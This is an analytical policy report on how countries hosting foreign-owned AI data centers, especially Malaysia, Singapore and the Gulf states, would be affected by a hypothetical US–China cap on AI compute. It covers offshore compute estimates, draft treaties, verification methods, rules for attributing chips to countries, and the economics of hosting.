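# How countries that host AI data centers would respond to a United States–China cap on computing power

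## The host states, their data centers and the idea of a cap

Companies build and run AI systems on large numbers of specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. Much of the world's compute is located outside the country where its user is headquartered. A host state is a country that has, or is building, data centers that serve mainly foreign owners or customers. Examples include Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India.

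If the United States and China agreed to limit the compute used to train AI, or the compute that each side holds, some of that compute would be in host states that took no part in the negotiations. Here, "the cap" means that hypothetical agreement. No such agreement exists, so any claim about how a host would respond is an inference from how hosts, companies and the two powers behave now.

### One building, four roles

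American export rules bar Nvidia, the dominant American chip designer, from shipping its most advanced chips to China. A Chinese firm that wants to train a large language model on them can rent them in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, where a Singaporean or Malaysian operator owns the chips and keeps them in a data center. The firm's engineers stay in China, send their code and data over the network, and download the finished model. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, relays the Financial Times's account of two of China's largest technology companies working in roughly this way, with non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia owning and running the machines. An executive at a Singapore data center called it "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

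This arrangement involves four parties, which can come from four countries. Malaysia has the territory, courts, customs posts and power grid. The building's owner controls the electricity, cooling and physical access. The owner of the chips decides who may log in, and the user decides what the chips compute. In colocation, the chip owner rents space and power in someone else's building for its own servers. A hyperscaler (a large cloud company such as Amazon or Alibaba) may instead own both the building and the chips.

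The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how a data center's backers, host, chip owner and users can be in different countries. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites reports that Megaspeed bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, a company backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal probe, and American investigators suspect that Megaspeed supplied compute to Chinese customers. If they are right, the plan would have put Singaporean-owned chips in an American-backed data center in Malaysia for users in China.

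The user is also the easiest of the four to replace. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses for supplying significant compute abroad to Chinese-headquartered firms (the remote-access rule). Within about a week, operators across Asia were trying to sell the same capacity to American clients, according to the head of a compute exchange interviewed in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A chip can pass from a Chinese user to an American one without being moved. The drafters of a cap would have to decide whether such a chip counts against the limit of the territory, the owner or the user, and the answer could change from one month to the next.

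It also matters what the user does with the chips. Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for users; the same hardware can do both. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that peak the run achieves, times its length in seconds. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. In October 2026 the Chinese company Tencent signed a five-year lease with Oracle, an American cloud company, for about 100,000 chips. If those had been H100s, running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak, the sum would be:

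100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Oracle cancelled the lease within weeks, after American officials raised concerns. Still, the example shows the difference between two things a cap might limit, the size of a single training run (the product on the right) and the stock of chips. Analysts measure that stock in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Tencent could have carried out a very large run without owning any of the chips, so a limit on chips owned would not have covered it.

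### Why a cap would reach past the two countries

The American case for slowing AI development rests largely on concern about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from a China-focused research firm, sets out the reasoning: if full self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can limit itself only if China slows in parallel. The people who argue this way mostly want tighter export controls. A cap would be the way to slow both countries by negotiation.

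Either route fails if developers can simply use compute in other countries. If the two governments counted only chips on their own soil, a Chinese developer at its limit could rent chips in Johor, and an American one could rent them in Abu Dhabi or Mumbai. One side may be more tempted to do this than the other. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says the United States has about 16 times China's compute for AI training, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Russian trade outlet ServerNews' summary of a South China Morning Post report. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms and projects a smaller gap, peaking at seven times in 2027 if Washington takes a transactional line with Beijing. On either measure, a cap at the same absolute level for both countries would bind American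 firms first. A cap that froze the present ratio would bind both countries' firms, and Beijing would then care a great deal about how the chips its firms rent abroad were counted.

Chinese firms could also rent computing power inside the United States, which the November rule, as written, does not cover. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that they have relied mainly on Southeast Asia, most likely because Washington has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence within its own borders. Information on Chinese renting in the United States is thin, so this is an informed guess. A cap would strengthen the motive to rent elsewhere, since a firm hiding a training run from the other power would naturally look to third countries rather than that power's territory.

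### How much of China's compute is abroad

According to IFP's October 2026 estimates, which are the most widely quoted, China would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about 1 million of them used remotely in other countries, and 8.8 million at the end of 2027, with 2.8 million used remotely. These totals appear in 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, a South Korean report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. It says remote use accounts for 24 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and smuggled chips for another 22 percent. iG, a Brazilian site carrying a Deutsche Welle report, gives the same 24 percent, places three-quarters of the foreign sites in Southeast Asia, and says the remote share would rise to 31 percent by the end of 2027.

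The percentages and the totals do not quite match. One million is 22 percent of 4.6 million, but 1.1 million, which a newspaper might well round down, would be 24 percent. More importantly, the forecast assumes that the trend from before the November rule continues. On that assumption, remote compute accounts for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China would add in 2027, or more than two-fifths of the growth. The 2.8 million figure is therefore better evidence of how much computing power Chinese firms were on course to rent than of how much they will get.

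In a separate model from November 2026, ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute makes up roughly a fifth of China's supply. It puts the share at about a third, or some 1.2 million H100-equivalents, of the compute that Chinese developers can use to train the most advanced models. Such training needs thousands of chips working together, and the chips that Chinese firms rent sit in much larger clusters than chips made in China. The one-third figure is therefore more relevant to a cap on training. ChinaTalk calls its numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

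That caution is warranted. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, China has about 6 million H100-equivalents, some 30 percent more than IFP's figure for almost the same date. In the spring, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million by adding up the workloads that China's AI industry has to run, close to the 2.7 million that a colleague had reached by counting chips. ChinaTalk then put the remote share above a third. The later drop to a fifth came with a new model, so it doesn't show that Chinese firms had begun to rent less.

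Smuggling accounts for some of the spread. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Yet an error of half a million in China's total would change IFP's estimate of the offshore share by only two or three percentage points. How much computing power Chinese firms rent is harder to estimate. IFP, as quoted by iG, says that cloud providers and data center developers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much each one uses, that Chinese firms publish very little, and that some rent through intermediaries. Global sales give only a loose upper limit. Cassia King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available for anyone to rent.

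Data on individual sites offer a firmer check. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's tracking of large data centers to count the computing power added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. It counted about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, which makes a rented total of around a million plausible. Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants. IFP puts a quarter of the sites outside Southeast Asia, which may mean that Epoch AI's tracking misses smaller or less visible ones.

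Some evidence suggests that developers use the offshore chips to train models as well as to run finished ones. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which finds signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could have got the chips only by renting or smuggling them, and the analysis does not show which they did. DeepSeek is a partial exception among the best-known developers. According to Jacobs, it stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans tightened and could continue training in China.

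### Capacity by host

Figures for host states are usually in gigawatts of electricity, which do not convert neatly into H100-equivalents. They cover every kind of data center, including those that store photographs and run payroll systems, so they overstate the compute that a cap on AI would affect. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* gives such a figure for Singapore. The other entries below come from ChinaTalk and cover only compute with known or suspected Chinese users.

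| Place | Holder of the site | Main foreign users | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Various, in more than 70 facilities | Alibaba and ByteDance among others | 1.6 gigawatts, all uses | Operating |
| Johor (Malaysia) and Batam (Indonesia) | DayOne, Bridge Data Centres, Oracle | Probably Chinese firms | About 0.7 million H100-equivalents added January–October 2026 | Operating |
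| Malaysia | Bridge Data Centres | Megaspeed and its customers | 68.4 megawatts | Planned at one point |
| Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand | ByteDance and Alibaba | The same two firms | 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips | US returned the license applications without action |

With the chips in the last row, ByteDance and Alibaba would have filled three of the four roles themselves, leaving the host to provide only the territory. They would also have added about as much compute as China now rents in total. Applications and announcements on this scale are common in the industry and are weak evidence of what is running.

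In the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, the most important foreign companies are American. These hosts matter to a cap mainly because American firms might put compute there that they could not keep at home. The two groups are not entirely separate, however. DAMAC, an Emirati developer, reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia compute, and 정 reports that it called off a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the remote-access rule took effect. An Emirati company can thus own data centers in another host state while its own government seeks American tenants.

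### Where the talks stand

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither arrangement places any limit on chips. Trump said the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. If he meant that literally, he would have no reason to want a cap, though he might still accept one that mainly slowed China.

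The two leaders met again in November, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. Days before Trump left for the meeting, the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule, which unilaterally restricted China's offshore compute. The two governments did not agree on a compute cap in Shenzhen, and they have not agreed on one anywhere else. Rhodium Group's December 2 note tests two American policies: sending Chinese demand for remote compute through American hyperscalers, or enforcing the controls in full. The firm expects Washington to muddle along somewhere between the two, and the note does not test a jointly agreed limit. For now, host states have to deal with American export rules, which restrict Chinese users but not American ones, whereas a cap would require hosts to restrict both.

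## What a cap would ask of a host state

The United States and China could cap the size of a training run, the total compute each side holds, or the construction of new capacity. What a host state could still sell would depend on their choice.

If the limit applied to training runs, no developer could use more than a fixed number of FLOP to train one model. A host would lose the largest training contracts, but its data centers could still run finished models for users, train smaller ones and do ordinary cloud work. Since the same chips can do all of this, operators would have to prove that a cluster sold for inference was not also training a model.

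A limit on total compute would count all chips, whether they were used for training or inference, so every new data center would use part of an allowance. Malaysia could still offer land and electricity, but an American or Chinese company that put 50,000 chips there would leave room for 50,000 fewer at home.

A halt to new capacity would affect hosts very unequally. Data centers already running would keep their customers and could probably raise prices, since demand would keep growing. A country with mostly plans and half-finished buildings would have little to sell. Singapore's data centers are already operating, so it would do better than a host that expects to build most of its capacity in the next few years. Singapore's advantage would shrink as chips wore out, unless owners could replace them.

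### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Researchers have drafted treaties that turn these limits into specific duties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization concerned that AI much smarter than humans would lead to human extinction, so the limits they propose are strict. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

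Articles II and IV limit training. Members would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Tencent could have carried out a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 300 times the limit, on its cancelled Oracle lease. Members would also cap further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect at 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present in the data center. These rules apply to everyone within a member's jurisdiction, so without an exemption, a Malaysian university training a mid-sized model in Johor would need the agreement of both powers.

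Under Article V, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. The host would have 120 days to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and would have to update it every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before anyone moved AI chips, even within the country. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, although the owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely.

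Inference on existing models could continue under the constant supervision required by Article VII, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The coalition could also order slower connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth than inference, so a cluster with slow links can in practice only run finished models. A host would keep its inference business, but an operator that had paid for fast networking would get much less value from it.

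Hosts would have little say in running the treaty. Under Article III, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, decides by consensus. Each member can also veto decisions of the technical body that carries out inspections. Under Article XIV, the Council can amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, who may only make recommendations. If the Council ordered a surprise inspection under Article X, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, though it could object to individual inspectors. The Council's members would pay for the technical body.

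Staying outside would be worse for most hosts. Under Article VI, members would by default not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a host that stayed out could not count on keeping the AI data centers it already had. Its companies could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless the coalition banned that too. Article XII allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware in any country they credibly believe is working toward superintelligence. The researchers expect nearly all states to join a coalition that both powers lead. This seems plausible for hosts that import all their advanced chips, though they would be joining more from coercion than consent.

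The draft has no national allowances, only an option to limit annual chip production worldwide, so it does not determine how many chips third countries such as India or the Emirates would get. It also does not compensate hosts whose training customers leave. In a note on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest that the powers could move key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner quit the treaty. Some hosts would then hold the powers' compute as security. The note does not name these countries or explain who would order the seizure.

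An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require less monitoring but could take more business away from hosts. It also sets its main limit at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. Unlike the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, it would ban deploying, possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. Read literally, it would stop a data center in Johor from running existing models above the limit for customers. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so the ban would remove much of the inference business that the Scher draft leaves intact.

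The Miotti–Wasil draft is looser on almost everything else. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware, and they would negotiate the inspection rules and an international agency later. All members would review the limit at an annual conference, which gives hosts more say. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so the United States and China could start it by themselves. It has no terms for countries that stay out, so a developer could move its training to one of them.

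### How far today's American control is from a cap

The November remote-access rule already contains a compute threshold, and a host might assume that complying with it would go most of the way toward complying with a cap. Suppliers need a license when a data center, or a group of linked ones, gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is 990 × 16, or 15,840. At 40 percent of a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second:

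12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

758 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.03 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (3.03 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 38 days

A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power just under the American threshold, without a license, and exceed the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in less than six weeks. If the chips used 8-bit numbers and ran at half of peak speed, as in their faster scenario, it would take about 15 days. The American threshold is also 47 times as high as the 16 H100s at which they would require a cluster to be declared.

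Other proposals set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. The table shows how long two clusters would take to reach each level, under the same assumptions as above.

| Training run | Treatment | 758 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
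|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval under Scher and colleagues' draft | 9 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Banned under the same draft | 38 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Banned under one other proposal | 1 year | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Banned under two other proposals | 105 years | 10 months |

Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, 758 chips would be harmless and a Tencent-sized training run would be legal. Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, about the peak speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A host could accept limits like these far more easily than the Scher draft, because most of its training customers could stay.

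The American rule differs from a cap in more than the size of its threshold. A Chinese company with a license could train a model of any size, and the threshold doesn't apply to American companies. A host state could therefore comply fully with the rule and still allow training runs that a cap would forbid.

### Whose chips are they?

A limit on each power's total compute needs a rule for whether offshore chips count against the limit of the country where they are located, the owner's country or the user's country. For example, the rule would have to cover 100,000 chips in Johor that an American company owns and rents to a Chinese developer.

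| Chips count by | Whose limit they use up | Who gains by moving compute abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia's, or nobody's if Malaysia has no limit | Developers from both powers |
| Owner | The United States' | Developers that rent from companies in countries without a limit |
| User | China's | Only developers that can hide who they are |

Counting computing power by territory is the simplest method and the easiest to exploit. If Malaysia had no limit, the United States and China could both expand there freely, and hosts would gain much business. None of the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms already use abroad would count toward China's cap. Negotiators could close this loophole by giving Malaysia its own limit, but then Malaysian companies would compete with foreign tenants for the same allowance.

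If the cap counted chips by owner, a Chinese developer renting American-owned chips would train on the American allowance, which Washington would be unlikely to tolerate for long. The obvious next step would be to transfer the chips to a Singaporean or Emirati company, which would have no limit of its own. American developers could also avoid the cap by selling their chips to a foreign company and renting them back.

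If chips counted toward the cap of the user's country, a Chinese developer would get no extra room under the cap by openly renting chips in Johor. But it could still rent them through a Malaysian company that appeared to be the customer. The totals would also change whenever a tenant from one country replaced a tenant from another.

Washington has tried versions of all three. Its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule set countrywide ceilings on computing power in dozens of "middle-tier" countries, including India and the United Arab Emirates, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains. The ceilings did not apply to approved operators, and the government never enforced the rule. Other controls depended on who acquired the chips. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's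 *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts the new position with the Commerce Department's earlier advice that supplying computing capacity was not subject to export rules.

The November rule depends mainly on who uses the chips, but ownership also matters. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries now need a license unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. American negotiators would probably start by proposing to count computing power by user, at least for Chinese firms. Beijing would have reason to prefer counting by territory, which would leave the computing power it rents abroad out of its total.

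The Scher draft avoids the problem because it limits training runs and makes each state responsible for the chips within its jurisdiction. Its commentary on research bans describes a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third, and it holds all three states responsible. Shared responsibility works for a ban on an activity, but not for a limit on national totals, because the same chip cannot be counted three times.

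### What verification needs from the host

Each attribution rule would also need different evidence, some of which the United States and China can collect without the host's consent. To count by territory, they could start with satellite images, which Koopmanschap and Barten conclude reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because of their large cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify because one with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an operator could also hide its site from them.

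Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the limit. At 40 percent of peak, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing a high limit, but enforcing a low one would depend on finding sites that satellites cannot reliably detect.

Ownership is also partly visible from outside the host country. Epoch AI, as cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 percent. Manufacturers' sales records, most of which are outside the host countries, would also help. They show the first buyer more reliably than later ones, so a series of resales could hide the current owner.

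Neither method shows who is using the chips or whether they are training a model. For that, verification needs several things from the host:

- Inspectors need visas, entry to buildings and permission to stay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as possible with today's technology, but they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. This is why Scher and colleagues add cameras and automatic measurements.
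- To check a chip count, inspectors need serial numbers that they can compare with the register, and customs records of chips entering or leaving the country.
- Customer records are essential for counting by user. Only two of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten include know-your-customer checks, which require a compute supplier to find out who its customers are and who owns them. Most of the proposals concentrate on what the chips are doing, which suits a limit on training runs better than a limit on each power's total.
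- Electricity companies can identify large, steady loads. A 10-megawatt load could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a factory, so power data mostly tells inspectors where to look.

Drones and aircraft could take closer pictures than satellites, but the host can refuse them its airspace.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on what chips are doing assume a known chip owner that cooperates with the inspectors. In Johor, inspectors might need cooperation from an American chip owner, a separate company that owns the building, a Chinese tenant and the Malaysian government. Any of them could cause delays. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may cause trouble before technical ones do. This is a large omission for a host state, because most of what a cap would require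 of it is legal and political.

### Three situations a host could face

A host's choices would also depend on how well the agreement was working. In the simplest case, both powers keep to the cap and each has enough evidence to believe the other is too. They would then ask the host for much the same things, and neither would have much reason to buy hidden capacity, meaning undeclared compute that a host lets a power use beyond the cap.

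Alternatively, the United States and China might both sign, but each might suspect the other of cheating, without proof, and fear falling behind if it alone complied. Washington would want to know more about Chinese tenants in Johor, and Beijing about American tenants in Abu Dhabi, but each would prefer less scrutiny of its own tenants. The Scher draft requires both powers to consent to a surprise inspection, so the suspected one could block it. The other would probably turn to its intelligence services or pressure the host state directly.

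The United States or China could also leave the agreement, either by formally withdrawing or by openly exceeding the limits. The Miotti–Wasil draft requires six months' notice of withdrawal and the Scher draft requires twelve. Scher and colleagues would also make the departing state give up the AI clusters on its own territory, but they do not say what would happen to chips it owned or rented elsewhere. If China left and Malaysia stayed, Chinese developers could still be using chips in Johor. Unless the Executive Council had admitted new members, the United States would be its only remaining member, and Malaysia would have to decide whether to cut off Chinese developers on US instructions.

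## What hosting earns, and for whom

A host country's willingness to enforce the cap would depend partly on how much enforcement would cost and who in the country would bear the cost. Data centers earn large rents, but most of the money goes abroad.

### Where a dollar of rent goes

Suppose a company buys a rack of Nvidia chips, puts it in someone else's building in Johor and rents out the compute. Recent purchase orders put the price at about $5 million, according to Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, and the rack draws up to 140 kilowatts. For illustration, assume that it lasts five years and that the company borrows 80 percent of the price at 10 percent interest. Assume also that space costs $150 per kilowatt a month, that cooling adds 40 percent to the electricity bill and that power costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. These are round numbers, not Malaysian prices. The yearly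 costs are then:

Chips: $5 million ÷ 5 = $1,000,000

Interest: $2 million average debt × 10% = $200,000

Space: 140 × $150 × 12 = $252,000

Electricity: 140 × 1.4 × 8,760 hours × $0.12 ≈ $206,000

The total cost is about $1.66 million. The data center firm American Compute estimates that a cluster funded mostly by debt must be rented about 80 percent of the time to break even. Natixis, a French investment bank, used that figure in a November 2026 report covered in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. American Compute modeled a different Nvidia system, so the figure applies only roughly here. If costs equal 80 percent of the rent from a fully rented rack, that rent is about $2.07 million a year, and each dollar of it divides as follows.

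| Recipient | Cents | Where the money goes in the Johor example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker and its suppliers | 48 | Almost all abroad |
| Chip owner, before tax and staff | 20 | Often Singapore |
| Building owner | 12 | Often foreign investors, after paying Malaysian builders and landowners |
| Power company | 10 | Malaysia |
| Lender | 10 | Banks in Southeast Asia, Europe and China |

The table has no row for the treasury because the treasury taxes what the others earn in Malaysia. Different assumptions would move several cents between rows, but the chips would still be the largest cost by far.

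*Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from AMRO, an organization that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, reaches a compatible result by a different method. AMRO estimates that Malaysia captures only about 30 percent of the value added from building and equipping a data center, mostly through construction, but about 70 percent of the value added from operating expenses, which are mainly leasing and utilities. The 70 percent figure is probably too high, because AMRO treats most lease payments as local income. According to Natixis, American private equity firms own four of Southeast Asia's ten largest operators, so part of the rent leaves the country as profit.

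### Why approved investment is not income

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Much of this planned spending is on imported machines. If companies built everything and AMRO's 30 percent local share held, about RM37 billion would stay in Malaysia, spread over years of construction. Sales are much smaller than approvals, even across several countries. *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026), from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, puts the 2025 market for data center services at $8.7 billion for six countries combined.

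Importing $1 billion of chips adds $1 billion to a country's investment and $1 billion to its imports, which economists subtract when they calculate GDP, so the purchase does not change GDP. VietnamPlus reported that Malaysia's central bank governor attributed a rise in imports in 2025 mainly to data center construction and upgrades. Hosting adds to GDP later, when foreign customers start paying. An economist at Bank Muamalat, quoted in The Star's *Setting up to benefit from future investments* (2026), says data centers have already increased Malaysia's exports of services.

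Tax incentives delay the public share further. A new operator in Malaysia can choose an allowance worth 60 or 100 percent of its capital spending, or a reduced tax rate of 10 or 15 percent, depending on the conditions it meets. It can set the allowance against taxable income for up to ten years, according to White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?*. An operator with $1 billion in capital spending and a taxable profit of $100 million a year would pay $240 million over a decade at Malaysia's standard 24 percent rate, $100 million at the 10 percent rate, and nothing with a 100 percent allowance set against all of each year's income. Some of these operators would have gone elsewhere without the incentive, so the treasury has not necessarily given up all $240 million. But because of the incentive, the treasury would lose little corporate tax if a cap drove away a tenant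 in the first few years.

Finished data centers employ few people. AMRO gives 30 to 50 permanent jobs for most sites, and Zaikariah (2026), in *Extracting green premium from data centres*, says that even a hyperscale one may employ as few as 150. Tengku Zafrul, chairman of the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), objects that judging data centers by headcount is like judging a highway by its toll collectors. He points to suppliers and to a requirement of up to 40 percent local content in Business Today's *Data Centre’s Indirect Economic Contribution Much Greater, Says MIDA Chairman* (2026). He is right that headcount misses suppliers, but his comparison is weaker on users, because a Malaysian highway mostly carries Malaysians, while Zaikariah finds that the data centers mainly serve foreign clients.

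### Landlords, part-owners and markets

*Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) argues that Malaysia's government talks about an "AI Nation" in its official plans, but its working policies treat data centers as foreign-owned assets to attract and regulate. Malaysians earn money from land, construction, electricity and some of the buildings, all of which other countries can also sell. *The AI boom is lifting economies across Asia* (Ang, 2026) quotes Danny Quah, a Singapore economist, who calls the power and resources behind data centers "commodifiable" and expects no country to keep an advantage in them.

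If a cap limited training but not inference, Malaysia would lose its best customers first. Chinese firms that need advanced chips for AI training have been the fastest-growing and more lucrative part of the market, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*. The data centers could switch to inference, since Johor is close to Singapore's undersea cables and can serve users across the region without much delay. Operators would bear most of the loss, at least at first. Malaysia's trade minister told Parliament in October that data centers would have to pay for the electricity they had contracted for even if they did not use it, as The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026) reports.

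Data center operators in Singapore also rent space to foreign companies, but the country has less to lose from a limit on training. Keppel, a large local operator, has committed most of its data centers there mainly to American hyperscalers. Another operator, Digital Realty, expects its next site to host mostly inference and high-performance computing, according to The Business Times' *Chilling effect*.

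The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have bought into the business through state funds. G42, in which Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund holds a stake, and Humain, a company set up by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, build data centers with American partners. In the example above, a state that owned the chips, the building and the power company would collect 42 cents of each dollar, compared with 10 cents for a state that owned only the power company. It would also carry the risk of weak demand. If customers rented the rack only half the time, the rack would bring in about $1.04 million a year against costs of $1.66 million.

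A limit on training would probably hurt the Gulf states more per chip than it would Malaysia. The Gulf states' populations are small, so they would have to sell most of their inference abroad. Owners of former training clusters everywhere would be trying to do the same, so rental prices would probably fall. But a state fund can tolerate years of losses that would bankrupt a small cloud company.

India's main asset is its users. American AI companies reach them through the telecoms groups Reliance and Bharti Airtel, which supply local infrastructure, payment systems and customers. In *Southeast Asia's costly AI bargain with US tech giants*, an opinion article that favors collective ownership of AI, Azeez (2026) objects that the American companies keep control of the models and the data. He says that Southeast Asia gets little from similar deals beyond 6 to 18 months of free access to apps.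 He leaves out electricity sales, construction work and whatever users gain from the apps, but he is right that the American companies own the models. India would lose least from a limit on training alone, because its users would still need inference. Most of its losses would lie in the future, in foreign training contracts it hoped to win and Indian models too large for the limit.

### How much of the business is Chinese

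Natixis estimated in November 2026 that 32 percent of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia was China-linked. This base case uses the owners and tenants Natixis could identify. The share rose to 63 percent when it assumed that every unknown tenant was Chinese. The estimates were above 45 percent for both Malaysia and Thailand, and around 15 percent for Singapore.

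The 31 points between the two totals are capacity whose tenants Natixis could not identify. If those tenants were Chinese as often as the known ones, and the base case counted none of them, the share would be:

32 ÷ (100 − 31) ≈ 46 percent

The unknown tenants may not resemble the known ones. Chinese firms that fear American restrictions have more reason to stay anonymous, which would raise the Chinese share, but small local customers also attract little notice, and counting them would lower it.

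Data on who uses the region's data centers are poor, partly because 84 percent of the centers are colocation sites, which house their customers' servers. In the United States, companies build 48 percent of data centers for themselves, so the owner is more often the user. Chai finds that counting the big cloud companies in Malaysia suggests a balance between American and Chinese firms, but that Chinese workloads may rival or exceed American ones once colocation is included.

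Industry sources disagree widely about how much capacity even the largest tenant, ByteDance, leases. Several industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90 percent of the computing capacity in Johor. A source familiar with DayOne, one of the biggest operators there, said that TikTok, ByteDance's video app, had less than 40 percent of the company's bookings and used ordinary processors rather than AI chips. The same source said that four of DayOne's five largest customers were non-Asian, including Oracle. Johor had around 80 percent of Malaysia's capacity in 2024, by AMRO's count, so a 90 percent share there would give ByteDance about 72 percent of the national total, well above most estimates for all Chinese tenants together. The sources who gave the 90 percent figure may have been counting only AI chips.

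Oracle's presence on the list also does not show who uses the machines, because an American tenant can have a Chinese customer. Tencent's cancelled lease, for example, was with Oracle.

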